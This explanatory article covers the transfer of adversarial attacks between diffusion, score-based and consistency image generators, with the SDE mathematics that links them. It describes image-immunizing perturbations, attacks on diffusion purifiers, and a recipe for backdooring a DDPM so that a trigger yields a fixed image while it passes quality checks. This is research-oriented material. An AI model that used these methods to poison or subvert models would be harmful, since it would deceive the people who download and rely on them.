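# Whether adversarial attacks transfer between diffusion, score-based and consistency generative models

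## The three kinds of model and the attacks made on them

Diffusion, score-based and consistency models are related kinds of generative model, which are trained networks that turn random noise into new images, sounds or other data resembling their training examples. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training that makes its output go wrong. The attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was built for. Transfer matters to defenders as much as to attackers. Someone who alters a photograph to disrupt image generators before posting it cannot know which generator a stranger will use. A company that tested a defence on a diffusion model would want to know whether the result still holds if it switches to a faster consistency model.

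### Making images out of noise

All three kinds of model depend on a network that can remove noise from an image. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the standard early diffusion model, known as DDPM. It turns an image into almost pure noise over 1,000 steps, each of which fades the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve). Training picks one of the 1,000 noise levels at random, mixes that much noise into an image and has the network predict the noise that was added. The penalty is the squared error of the prediction.

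Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise. Coarse shapes emerge first and detail later. This procedure is called the sampler, and it is separate from the trained network. A survey by Truong, Dang and Le (2024), *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describes a faster sampler called DDIM, which can use an existing DDPM network without retraining. DDIM skips steps, and in its usual form it adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise always gives the same image.

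*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced score-based models a year before DDPM. Every possible image can be treated as a point in an enormous space, with probability concentrated around the realistic ones. The score at a point is the gradient of the log-density, like an arrow in the direction where the log-density rises fastest. Following the right arrows from any starting point would lead to a realistic image. But most of the space contains no training images, so a network can't learn the arrows there. Song and Ermon therefore added noise to the data, which spreads it into the empty regions, and trained one network to give the arrows at ten noise levels. Their model, NCSN, takes 100 small steps along the arrows at the highest noise level, each with some random jitter, then drops to the next level and repeats the process. This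 again uses the network 1,000 times.

Predicting noise and estimating the score are nearly equivalent. The added noise points away from the clean image, so its reverse points back towards the data. Ho and colleagues made this link explicit, and one stochastic differential equation later covered both models. Many researchers now use "diffusion model" and "score-based model" as synonyms. Truong and colleagues still list DDPM and NCSN as separate categories, which is useful when considering attacks because the two use different samplers. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a third formulation, flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data.

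*Consistency Models* (Song, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that smooth, deterministic paths also connect noise and data. These paths are the solutions of the probability flow ODE. An ordinary sampler follows such a path in small steps and calls the network at each one, whereas a consistency model maps any point on the path directly to the clean end. Training penalises the network if its outputs differ for two neighbouring points on the same path. The network must also return its input unchanged at the clean end, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by producing the same output for every input.

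The neighbouring points can come from an existing diffusion model, which makes the training a form of distillation, or from the data alone. Either way, the trained model can generate an image in one pass through the network, while diffusion models typically need 10 to 2,000 times the computation of a one-step generator. To improve quality, a user can add some noise back to the image and run the network again.

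The number of steps also matters to an attacker. To find the most harmful small change to an input, the attacker normally computes a gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a change in each pixel. With a many-step sampler, the attacker has to compute this back through every use of the network, and fresh noise added along the way changes the gradient from one run to the next. A one-step consistency model uses the network only once and adds no noise partway through.

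Popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion are latent diffusion models. An encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the diffusion happens on that array, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Pixel-space models have no such encoder. An attack on a latent model can therefore corrupt the encoder's output before the diffusion network runs.

### Three attacks

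The first kind of attack perturbs an image so that a model can no longer edit it convincingly. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of two men watching tennis. With the prompt "two men in a wedding", Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns it into a plausible wedding picture. The paper's method, PhotoGuard, adds a faint pattern to the photograph before it is edited, which makes the result unrealistic.

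PhotoGuard has two versions. The encoder attack looks for a perturbation that makes the compressed version of the photograph resemble that of some unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{grey}}\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder, $z_{\text{grey}}$ the compressed grey image and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The diffusion attack instead pushes the final edited image towards grey, which requires gradients through the sampler. Computing these took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues computed them through only a few of the sampler's steps. In their example, the edited image still showed the men in wedding suits after the encoder attack, with visible flaws, but showed no suits after the diffusion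 attack. The "attacker" here is the owner of the photograph, so much of the literature on perturbed images calls its attacks protection or immunization.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model instead of somebody's picture. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, trained a DDPM on photographs of faces. The model generates faces from ordinary noise, but when a pair of eyeglasses (the trigger) is superimposed on the noise, it generates one particular picture of a cat (the backdoor target).

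To plant the backdoor, Chou and colleagues added noise differently to some of the training examples. A normal example fades into pure noise, but a poisoned one starts as the cat and fades into a noisy picture that contains the eyeglasses, so the network also learns to get from the eyeglasses back to the cat. The intended victim downloads a ready-made model and checks its image quality, for instance by FID, a standard measure of how close generated images are to real ones. A good backdoor passes that check because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

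In the third case the main target is a classifier, a network that labels images, and the generative model is used to defend it. A small perturbation can make a classifier mislabel a picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed cleaning each picture before it reaches the classifier. The defence, called DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. There must be enough noise to mask the perturbation, but too much may change what the picture shows.

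An attacker who knows about DiffPure can mount an adaptive attack, computing gradients through the purifier and the classifier together to look for a perturbation that survives the cleaning. Earlier purifiers used score-based models, so purification is one task on which the model families can be compared.

Other attacks use a diffusion model only as a tool to fool an ordinary classifier. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes several. The diffusion model helps make the deceptive picture look natural, but the target is the classifier, so success against many classifiers is not evidence of transfer between generative models.

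This mistake is easy to make because the terms overlap. The name DiffAttack refers both to one such tool and to an unrelated attack on purification, described in *DiffAttack* (2023). In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), a "score-based attack" uses a classifier's output probabilities, which are unrelated to the score in a score-based model.

### Access and budget

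How impressive an attack is depends on what the attacker knew. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and all its trained weights, and can compute gradients directly. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the final outputs. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who can read the half-finished images between sampling steps, while *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses it for one who knows the classifier but not the purifier.

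If a sampler is random, an attacker who knows the model may or may not also know the random numbers it uses. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) treats knowing them as a separate and stronger setting. Two papers can therefore both report a white-box attack on the same purifier but test attackers with different knowledge.

An attacker without white-box access to the target model can compute the attack on a stand-in, called the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of this set-up, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends the target no queries while preparing the attack. The surrogate may be closely related to the target. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), for example, uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 in turn as surrogate and target. Success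 there is evidence about versions of one latent diffusion model, but hardly any evidence about score-based or consistency models.

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change an image. Digital images usually store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8, which is about 3 percent of the full range and hard to see. To stay within the budget, the usual algorithm (projected gradient descent) nudges all the values in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have moved too far, and repeats. The harm depends on the direction of the changes. When Salman and colleagues added random noise of the same size, the model's edits hardly changed.

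Budgets are comparable only on the same pixel scale. The 8/255 budget applies to pixel values from 0 to 1. Diffusion models commonly rescale pixels to between −1 and 1, where the same change is 16/255. Some attacks have no such pixel limit and require only that the image still look natural. Backdoors need a different measure, such as the share of training examples the attacker poisoned.

### Two meanings of transfer

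"Transfer" covers two claims of very different strength. Method transfer means that the same attack procedure works when rerun on another model. Direct transfer means that an input made to attack one model works unchanged on another.

PhotoGuard shows how far apart they can be. Salman and colleagues say that their methods can be applied to diffusion models other than Stable Diffusion 1.5. That is a claim about the procedure: given the weights of another model, one can solve the same optimization problem again. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, report that finished images of this kind give little protection against the commercial editors GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok. The two statements do not conflict. The owner of a photograph, though, needs the direct kind, because nobody outside those companies has the weights to rerun anything on. (The architectures are secret as well, so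 the failure does not reveal which difference between the models caused it.)

Studies often report method transfer as if it were direct transfer. When an attack succeeds on several kinds of model, the researchers may have had white-box access to each one and computed a new perturbation every time. The experiments in *DiffAttack* on score-based and DDPM-based purifiers were done this way. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, reports the two kinds of transfer separately. One test runs an existing attack against the new purifier, and the other reuses images perturbed to attack an older purifier, without changing them. *VOID* (2026) tests direct transfer between families by computing perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trying them on a latent consistency model.

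A backdoor is in a model's weights, so the eyeglasses trigger that Chou and colleagues trained into their model has no effect on a clean one. For backdoors, method transfer means using the same recipe to plant a backdoor in a second model. The original trigger can work on a second model only if that model inherited the backdoor, for example through distillation from a tampered teacher.

There are three views on when attacks should transfer between the families. The first is that if all three kinds of model are built on the same score, an attack that exploits it in one should work on the others. The second is that attacks don't transfer because the training objectives and samplers differ, so an attack tuned to one combination fails on another. The third is that transfer depends on whether two models share components such as the image encoder, whatever family they belong to.

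## One stochastic differential equation for all three

The argument that attacks should transfer starts from a stochastic differential equation. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) showed in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* that DDPM and NCSN approximate two versions of this equation, and that the score at every noise level is enough to generate data with either. Consistency models, introduced three years later, use the same equation. It gives simple formulas for converting one kind of model's output into another's, which an attacker needs to transfer a perturbation correctly.

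### Adding noise continuously

Song and colleagues let the number of noise levels, 1,000 in DDPM and ten in the original NCSN, grow without limit. The image then changes continuously with a time $t$, from clean data at $t=0$ to almost pure noise at $t=T$, and follows the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

Here $x$ is the noisy image, written as a long list of pixel values, and $dx$ is its change over a very short time $dt$. The drift $f(x,t)$ is the predictable part of the change. A drift of $-x/2$, for example, shrinks every pixel value steadily towards zero. The diffusion coefficient $g(t)$ sets the strength of the noise at time $t$, and $w$ is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk whose steps become very small and very frequent. A computer approximates the equation with short steps of length $\Delta t$:

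$$x(t+\Delta t) \approx x(t) + f(x,t)\,\Delta t + g(t)\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z$$

where $z$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, with one value per pixel. The square root appears because the variances of independent draws add up. A hundred short steps then contribute the same total variance as one step a hundred times as long.

The forward equation has no trainable parts. The designer chooses $f$ and $g$, and the data enter only as the starting point. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability density of noisy images at time $t$, then $p_0$ is the distribution of the data and $p_T$ is close to a plain Gaussian, whatever the data.

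### Running the equation backwards

To generate an image, the program has to go from $p_T$ back to $p_0$. A theorem that Brian Anderson published in 1982 gives the equation for the reverse journey:

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w}$$

Time now runs from $T$ down to 0, so $dt$ is negative, and $\bar{w}$ is Brownian motion in reversed time. The term $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$ is the score. The negative $dt$ cancels the minus sign in front of the score, so the score term pushes the image towards regions of higher density at each step. The designer already knows $f$ and $g$, so the network only has to learn the score.

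There is also a version without randomness, the probability flow ODE:

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt$$

It differs from the reverse SDE in two ways: the noise term is gone and the score has half the weight. If images start with the distribution $p_T$ and follow this equation backwards, they have the distribution $p_t$ at every time $t$, as they do under the SDE. To see why, consider how the density changes under the forward SDE. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

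$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\left(f\,p_t\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\,\nabla^2 p_t$$

whose first term describes the drift carrying probability along and whose second describes the noise spreading it out. Since $\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla \log p_t$, the second term equals $\nabla\cdot(\tfrac{1}{2}g^2 p_t \nabla\log p_t)$, and the two terms combine into

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\left(\left[f - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\,\nabla\log p_t\right]p_t\right)$$

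This is the equation for a density moved by drift alone, where the drift is the bracketed term in the probability flow ODE. So random spreading and a smooth flow away from dense regions change the distribution of images in the same way.

The reverse SDE can turn one starting noise into many different images, while the ODE turns it into only one. Conversely, according to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026), noise can be added to any deterministic flow without changing the distribution at any time, provided that a score term corrects the drift.

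### DDPM and NCSN as two cases

NCSN leaves the image at full strength and piles noise on top of it. Going from noise level $\sigma_{i-1}$ to the next level $\sigma_i$ means adding just enough Gaussian noise to make up the difference in variance:

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_{i-1}^2}\;z$$

As the steps shrink, this becomes the SDE with $f=0$ and $g(t)=\sqrt{d[\sigma^2(t)]/dt}$. The noisy image is $x_0 + \sigma z$, where $x_0$ is the clean image. Its variance keeps growing with $\sigma$, so Song and colleagues named this the variance-exploding (VE) case.

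DDPM fades the image while it adds noise:

$$x_i = \sqrt{1-\beta_i}\;x_{i-1} + \sqrt{\beta_i}\;z$$

where $\beta_i$ is a small number that sets the size of step $i$. For small $\beta$, $\sqrt{1-\beta}$ is about $1-\beta/2$, so in the limit the drift is $f=-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)x$ and the diffusion coefficient is $g=\sqrt{\beta(t)}$. If the pixel values start with a variance of 1, each step removes a fraction $\beta$ of the variance by fading and puts the same amount back as noise. The variance stays at 1, and this is the variance-preserving (VP) case.

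Solving the VP equation gives the noisy image at any time directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \exp\!\left(-\int_0^t \beta(u)\,du\right)$$

The signal coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ ("alpha-bar") falls from 1 for a clean image towards 0 for pure noise. The 2020 paper omits the bar, but many other papers use plain $\alpha$ for the coefficient of a single step, so conversions are easy to get wrong. With the settings that match Ho and colleagues' DDPM, $\beta(t)$ rises from 0.1 to 20 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. At $t = 1$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.00004, so the original image remains at less than 1 percent of its strength.

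The continuous equations closely approximate the step-by-step versions. When Song and colleagues compared the two at 1,000 noise levels, the amounts of signal and noise matched almost exactly.

DDPM's sampler is one of many possible numerical solutions of the reverse VP equation, while NCSN's sampler takes many random steps at each noise level before dropping to the next. Song and colleagues therefore split sampling into a predictor, which moves the image to a lower noise level, and a corrector, which adjusts the image at that level. DDPM uses only a predictor and NCSN only a corrector, but a program can combine the two with either network.

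### From predicted noise to score

DDPM's network predicts noise and NCSN's network estimates the score. The exact relation between them follows from a short calculation. In both cases the noisy image has the form

$$x_t = a\,x_0 + \sigma z$$

with $a=1$ for NCSN, and $a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ for DDPM. If the clean image $x_0$ were known, the density of $x_t$ would be a Gaussian with centre $a x_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of its logarithm is

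$$-\frac{x_t - a\,x_0}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{z}{\sigma}$$

The model doesn't know the clean image, and many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The score of the whole density is the average of this gradient over all of them, weighted by how probable each is given $x_t$. Song and colleagues prove this averaging step in *Consistency Models* for the case $a=1$, and the same proof works for DDPM. It gives

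$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid x_t]}{\sigma}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z\mid x_t]$ is the average noise given the noisy image. A network that minimises squared error when it predicts $z$ ends up predicting exactly that average. Writing $\hat z$ for the ideal network's prediction,

$$\hat z(x_t,t) = -\sigma\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x_t)$$

In words, the predicted noise is minus the noise level times the score.

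The training losses match too. Suppose a score network outputs $s$, and define its noise prediction as $-\sigma s$. NCSN penalises the squared distance between $s$ and $-z/\sigma$, and weights the penalty by $\sigma^2$. Multiplying out gives

$$\sigma^2\left\| s + \frac{z}{\sigma}\right\|^2 = \left\|\sigma s + z\right\|^2 = \left\| z - (-\sigma s)\right\|^2$$

which is DDPM's penalty on the predicted noise. With these weights, the only remaining differences between the two losses are the scale of the input image and the choice of noise levels.

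### Converting between the two scales

DDPM and NCSN place the same noisy image at different scales. Taking the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ out of the DDPM formula gives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\left(x_0 + \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;z\right)$$

The bracket is an NCSN image with noise level $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha}$. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of consistency models as purifiers, uses this form to match noise levels. Multiplying an NCSN image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ converts it to DDPM form, and dividing by the same factor converts it back.

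The same rescaling works on the whole equation. If $x$ follows the VP equation, then $x/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ has no drift, because the growing factor $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ exactly offsets the shrinkage that the drift causes. It therefore follows a VE equation with the noise level given above, and the ODE trajectories of the two equations are the same curves up to this rescaling.

A DDPM noise level with $\bar\alpha = 0.8$ matches an NCSN noise level of $\sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.5$, and the scale factor is $\sqrt{0.8}\approx 0.894$. If a clean pixel is 0.6 and its random draw is $z=1$, the NCSN pixel is $0.6 + 0.5\times 1 = 1.1$. The DDPM pixel is $0.894\times 0.6 + 0.447\times 1 \approx 0.984$, which is 0.894 times 1.1.

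Suppose an attacker adds 0.063 to the noisy NCSN pixel, which is the usual 8/255 budget rescaled to pixel values from −1 to 1. Converting to DDPM coordinates multiplies both the perturbation and the noise by 0.894, so the perturbation shrinks to 0.056 and the noise shrinks from 0.5 to 0.447. The perturbation is still about an eighth as large as the noise. If the attacker forgets to rescale, the DDPM network receives an image at a brightness and noise level it was never trained on, so we can't conclude anything about the two models if the attack fails.

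This correction is unnecessary if the attacker perturbs the clean photograph before noise is added, because DDPM's forward process then multiplies the perturbation by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ along with the rest of the image.

The score changes scale in the opposite direction. If the image shrinks by 0.894, the density varies over shorter distances, so its gradient grows by a factor of $1/0.894$:

$$\nabla\log p^{\text{VP}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}\;\nabla\log p^{\text{VE}}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}\right)$$

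The predicted noise needs no rescaling. In the example, the NCSN prediction is $-0.5$ times the score. The DDPM prediction is $-0.447$ times a score that is larger by a factor of $1/0.894$, which gives the same value. Predicted noise is therefore the convenient quantity for comparing two networks.

Different pixel ranges can add a second factor. Song and colleagues note that NCSN models usually take pixel values from 0 to 1, while DDPM models usually take them from −1 to 1. A noise level of 0.5 on the −1 to 1 scale is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

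### The consistency function and its two losses

A consistency model learns from the trajectories of the probability flow ODE. In the 2023 paper, Song and colleagues use the variance-exploding case with $g(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, which makes the noise level at time $t$ equal to $t$ itself. The ODE simplifies to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -t\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$$

Time $t$ runs from 0.002 to 80, for pixels between −1 and 1. The lower limit is slightly above zero because the numerical solution becomes unstable near zero. DDPM's signal coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to $t=0.5$. The noisiest part of DDPM's schedule, roughly the last 7 percent, corresponds to $t>80$ and has no counterpart in these consistency models.

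The consistency function $h$ maps any point of a trajectory to the trajectory's start, meaning its clean end:

$$h(x_t, t) = x_{t_{\min}}, \qquad t_{\min}=0.002$$

At the clean end $h$ must return its input, and the network meets this boundary condition by design, because its output is a mixture

$$h_\theta(x,t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(x,t)$$

where $F_\theta$ is an ordinary neural network with weights $\theta$. At $t_{\min}$ the coefficient $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 1 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0, so only the input remains.

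The consistency function differs from the clean image that a DDPM network can estimate in one step by subtracting its predicted noise. Li and colleagues show the difference with a data set of two numbers, 1 and −1. Suppose the noisy value is 0.2 at noise level $t=1$. It could have come from either number, with 1 slightly more likely, and DDPM's one-step estimate is their average weighted by probability, $\tanh(0.2)\approx 0.197$, which isn't in the data set. The ODE trajectory through 0.2 can't cross zero, so it ends at 1, which is the consistency function's output. Both answers follow from the same score, but the one-step estimate depends on it only at a single point, while the consistency function depends on it along the whole trajectory.

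The function $h_\theta$ can be trained with or without an existing diffusion model, and each method has its own loss. In both losses, $t'$ is a noise level and $t$ is the next one below it.

Consistency distillation needs a trained diffusion model as a teacher. Training takes a clean image $x$, adds noise to get $x_{t'} = x + t'z$, and then uses the teacher's score $s_\phi$ to take one small step along the ODE:

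$$\hat x_t = x_{t'} + (t'-t)\,t'\,s_\phi(x_{t'},t')$$

The loss compares the consistency model's outputs at the two points:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\; d\!\left(h_\theta(x_{t'},t'),\; h_{\theta^-}(\hat x_t,t)\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noise and noise levels, $\lambda(t)$ is a positive weight, and $d$ measures how different two images are. The parameters $\theta^-$ are a running average of earlier values of $\theta$. Training adjusts only $\theta$, so the output at the noisier point moves towards the output at the cleaner one. The boundary condition fixes the output at the lowest noise level, and correct values spread from there to higher noise levels.

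Consistency training needs no teacher. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\; d\!\left(h_\theta(x+t'z,t'),\; h_{\theta^-}(x+tz,t)\right)\right]$$

The same noise $z$ appears in both terms, in two different amounts. These two points don't usually lie on one trajectory, so it may seem strange that the method works. The explanation is the formula for the score as an average. For a known clean image, $-z/t'$ is an estimate of the score, wrong in the individual case but right on average. Putting it in place of the teacher's score in the small step gives

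$$x + t'z - (t'-t)\,z = x + tz$$

which is the second point in the loss. Song and colleagues prove that the two losses agree ever more closely as the steps shrink, if the teacher's score is exact and the solver takes simple straight steps like the one above.

A real teacher's score is not exact, so distillation and training without a teacher aim at different things. Song and colleagues also prove that a model with zero distillation loss reproduces the trajectories of the teacher's own ODE, up to an error that vanishes with the step size, so it learns the teacher's mistakes too. In their experiments, each distilled model also started from the teacher's weights, whereas the models trained without a teacher started from random weights. The significance of evidence on transfer from a diffusion model to a consistency model therefore depends heavily on which kind of consistency model the researchers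 used, since transfer from a teacher to its distilled model is the easier case.

Distillation also gave better images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the distilled model reached an FID of 3.55 in one step, compared with 8.70 for the model trained without a teacher. The diffusion teacher scored 2.04 but required 35 network evaluations per image.

Later versions drop the small steps. *FACM*, a 2025 paper on consistency training, uses the continuous-time form, which requires the output to stay constant as the input moves along its trajectory. This removes the error from finite steps, but training with this loss is known to be unstable.

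### Where flow matching fits in

Many current image generators use flow matching. The most popular variant, rectified flow, mixes image and noise along a straight line. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, list Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Ideogram 4 among the models built on it. If $s$ is the share of noise,

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,z$$

As $s$ increases, the image moves with velocity $z - x_0$, the difference between the noise and the clean image. The network sees only $x_s$ and learns to predict that difference by minimising squared error:

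$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|(z-x_0) - v_\theta(x_s,s)\right\|^2\right]$$

To generate an image, the program starts from noise and follows the learned velocity $v_\theta$ backwards to $s=0$. (Rao and Moyer count time in the opposite direction, from noise to data, which flips the sign of the velocity.) The lines between individual images and noise samples are straight, but the network learns the average velocity of all the lines through a point, so the paths it generates can curve.

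Taking out the factor $1-s$, as before, shows that this is an NCSN image with noise level $\sigma = s/(1-s)$, at yet another scale. The ideal velocity follows from the predicted noise, and hence from the score:

$$v(x_s,s) = \frac{\hat z - x_s}{1-s}$$

In the worked example, the NCSN noise level of 0.5 corresponds to $s = 1/3$, which gives a scale factor of $2/3$. Multiplying by this factor converts the noisy pixel value of 1.1 to 0.733 and the attacker's perturbation of 0.063 to 0.042. The formula gives a velocity of $(1-0.733)/0.667 = 0.4$, which equals the noise of 1 minus the clean value of 0.6. The table applies the same conversions to other noise levels.

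| NCSN noise level $\sigma$ | DDPM $\bar\alpha$ | Scale factor, NCSN to DDPM | Rectified-flow noise share $s$ | Scale factor, NCSN to rectified flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.894 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 80 | 0.00016 | 0.0125 | 0.988 | 0.0123 |

Lai and colleagues treat predictions of noise, clean image, score and velocity as interchangeable in this way. However, the conversion above holds only when the starting distribution is independent Gaussian noise. Flow matching in general can start from any distribution and follow other paths, as *Distribution Matching via Generalized Consistency Models* (2025) explains.

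*AlphaFlow* (2025), which studies a recent one-step method called MeanFlow, describes a family of models that can jump from any time on a trajectory to any earlier time, a mapping called a flow map. A consistency model is the special case that always jumps to the clean end, and an ordinary velocity network describes the limit of very short jumps. *ODE-free Neural Flow Matching for One-Step Generative Modeling* (2026) credits earlier work on flow maps with unifying consistency models and several distillation methods. Newer fast generators therefore usually have a different training loss from the 2023 consistency models but learn roughly the same kind of trajectory.

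Existing attack software may still need changes even when exact conversion formulas are available. Rao and Moyer study membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular image was in the training set. They argue that tests designed for diffusion models do not extend to flow matching, and derive new ones from the flow-matching training loss. In principle, someone could use the formulas to translate the older tests instead.

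### What the equation fixes and what it leaves open

The data distribution and the noise process determine the ideal score at every noise level, which in turn determines the ODE trajectories and the consistency function. Two perfectly trained models of the same data would therefore agree after the change of scale, whether they predicted noise, score or velocity. Song and colleagues found close agreement in practice between two networks of different depth. The argument does not cover models trained on different data, such as faces and bedrooms, because their ideal scores differ.

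The equation doesn't determine a network's size, layers or final weights, and every real network departs from the ideal score somewhere. Every good model of the same data is vulnerable to a perturbation that exploits the ideal score. But a perturbation may instead exploit one network's errors, and the equation gives no reason to expect another network to share them.

The weighting of the loss can also be chosen freely. In the 2020 framework, any positive weight $\lambda(t)$ leads to the same ideal score, given enough data and a large enough network, but a limited network does better at the noise levels that training emphasises. The choice can affect security as well as image quality. Rao and Moyer found that rectified-flow models trained with equal emphasis on all values of $s$ leaked the most information about their training images near $s=0.5$, where image and noise are mixed equally. Sampling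 the middle values less often during training, without changing the equation, reduced the leak on three image data sets and did not harm image quality.

The third choice, the sampler, has the most visible effect. Song and colleagues trained one network of each type on CIFAR-10 and generated images from each with several samplers, so each column of FID scores below compares samplers on the same weights.

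| Sampler | NCSN-type network (VE) | DDPM-type network (VP) |
|---|---|---|
| Random predictor, 1,000 steps | 4.79 | 3.21 |
| Probability flow ODE, 1,000 steps | 15.41 | 3.59 |
| Corrector only, 2,000 steps | 20.43 | 19.06 |
| Probability flow ODE with corrector, 1,000 steps each | 3.51 | 3.06 |

The SDE and the ODE would produce the same distribution of images with perfect scores and infinitely small steps. In practice, with trained networks and 1,000 steps, switching from the SDE to the ODE more than tripled the FID of the NCSN-type network and barely changed the FID of the other. The samplers can also differ in how strongly they damp a perturbation before it reaches the output.

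The equation applies to both pixels and the compressed arrays inside a latent diffusion model. In a latent model, $x_0$ is the encoder's output, so the ideal score is that of the distribution of encoded images. Two latent models with different encoders have different ideal scores even if they learned from the same photographs, and rescaling by a single factor cannot convert one into the other. The equation does not include the encoder, although a perturbed photograph has to pass through it first.

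## Why attacks might transfer between models that learn the same score

The strongest argument for transfer is that models trained on the same data approximate the same ideal score, so DDPMs, NCSNs and consistency models should all share its weak points.

A shared score is nearly enough for an attack method to transfer, because an attack whose loss contains the predicted noise or the score can be used on any of these models after the right conversion of scale. VillanDiffusion, a method for planting backdoors in several kinds of diffusion model, relies on this. Direct transfer is harder, because the attacker computes the input from one network's gradients and needs another network to react in the same way.

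### A weak point of the ideal score

Models of the earlier data set of two numbers, 1 and −1, are vulnerable to small changes near zero. At a noise level of 0.5, the ideal estimate of the clean value, given a noisy value $x$, is $\tanh(4x)$, which is steepest at zero. The probability flow ODE carries a noisy value of −0.05 to −1. If an attacker adds 0.1, the value becomes 0.05 and the ODE carries it to 1. The same attack works on any accurate model with a deterministic sampler and on any accurate consistency model, because in all of them zero separates the trajectories that end at −1 from those that end at 1.

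Image models presumably have similar dividing lines, for example where a noisy picture could become either a cat or a dog. An attacker could find such a line with one accurate model and use it against another. This would work only if the lines are in nearly the same places in real networks.

### Same starting noise, different networks

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely trained models agree by giving pairs of them the same starting noise, running each with a deterministic sampler and comparing the two images.

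Comparing the images two models produce from the same noise is a stricter test than comparing image quality, because two models can produce equally good images overall and still turn the same noise into unrelated pictures. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) constructs a vector field that samples a Gaussian distribution exactly even though it differs from the true score. The extra part of the field moves individual points but leaves the density unchanged. A good FID is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same score.

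To compare two images, Zhang and colleagues used a copy-detection network, which summarises each image as a list of numbers. The similarity of the images is the cosine of the angle between the lists. The reproducibility score of two models is the share of 10,000 starting noises for which the similarity exceeds 0.6. The main comparison covered seven models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Network | Noise process | Sampler |
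|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, version 4 | U-Net | VP | Fast ODE solver |
| DDPM, version 6 | U-Net | Sub-VP | ODE |
| Multistage | U-Net in three stages | VP | Fast ODE solver |
| EDM | U-Net | VP | Heun ODE solver |
| U-ViT | Transformer | VP | Fast ODE solver |
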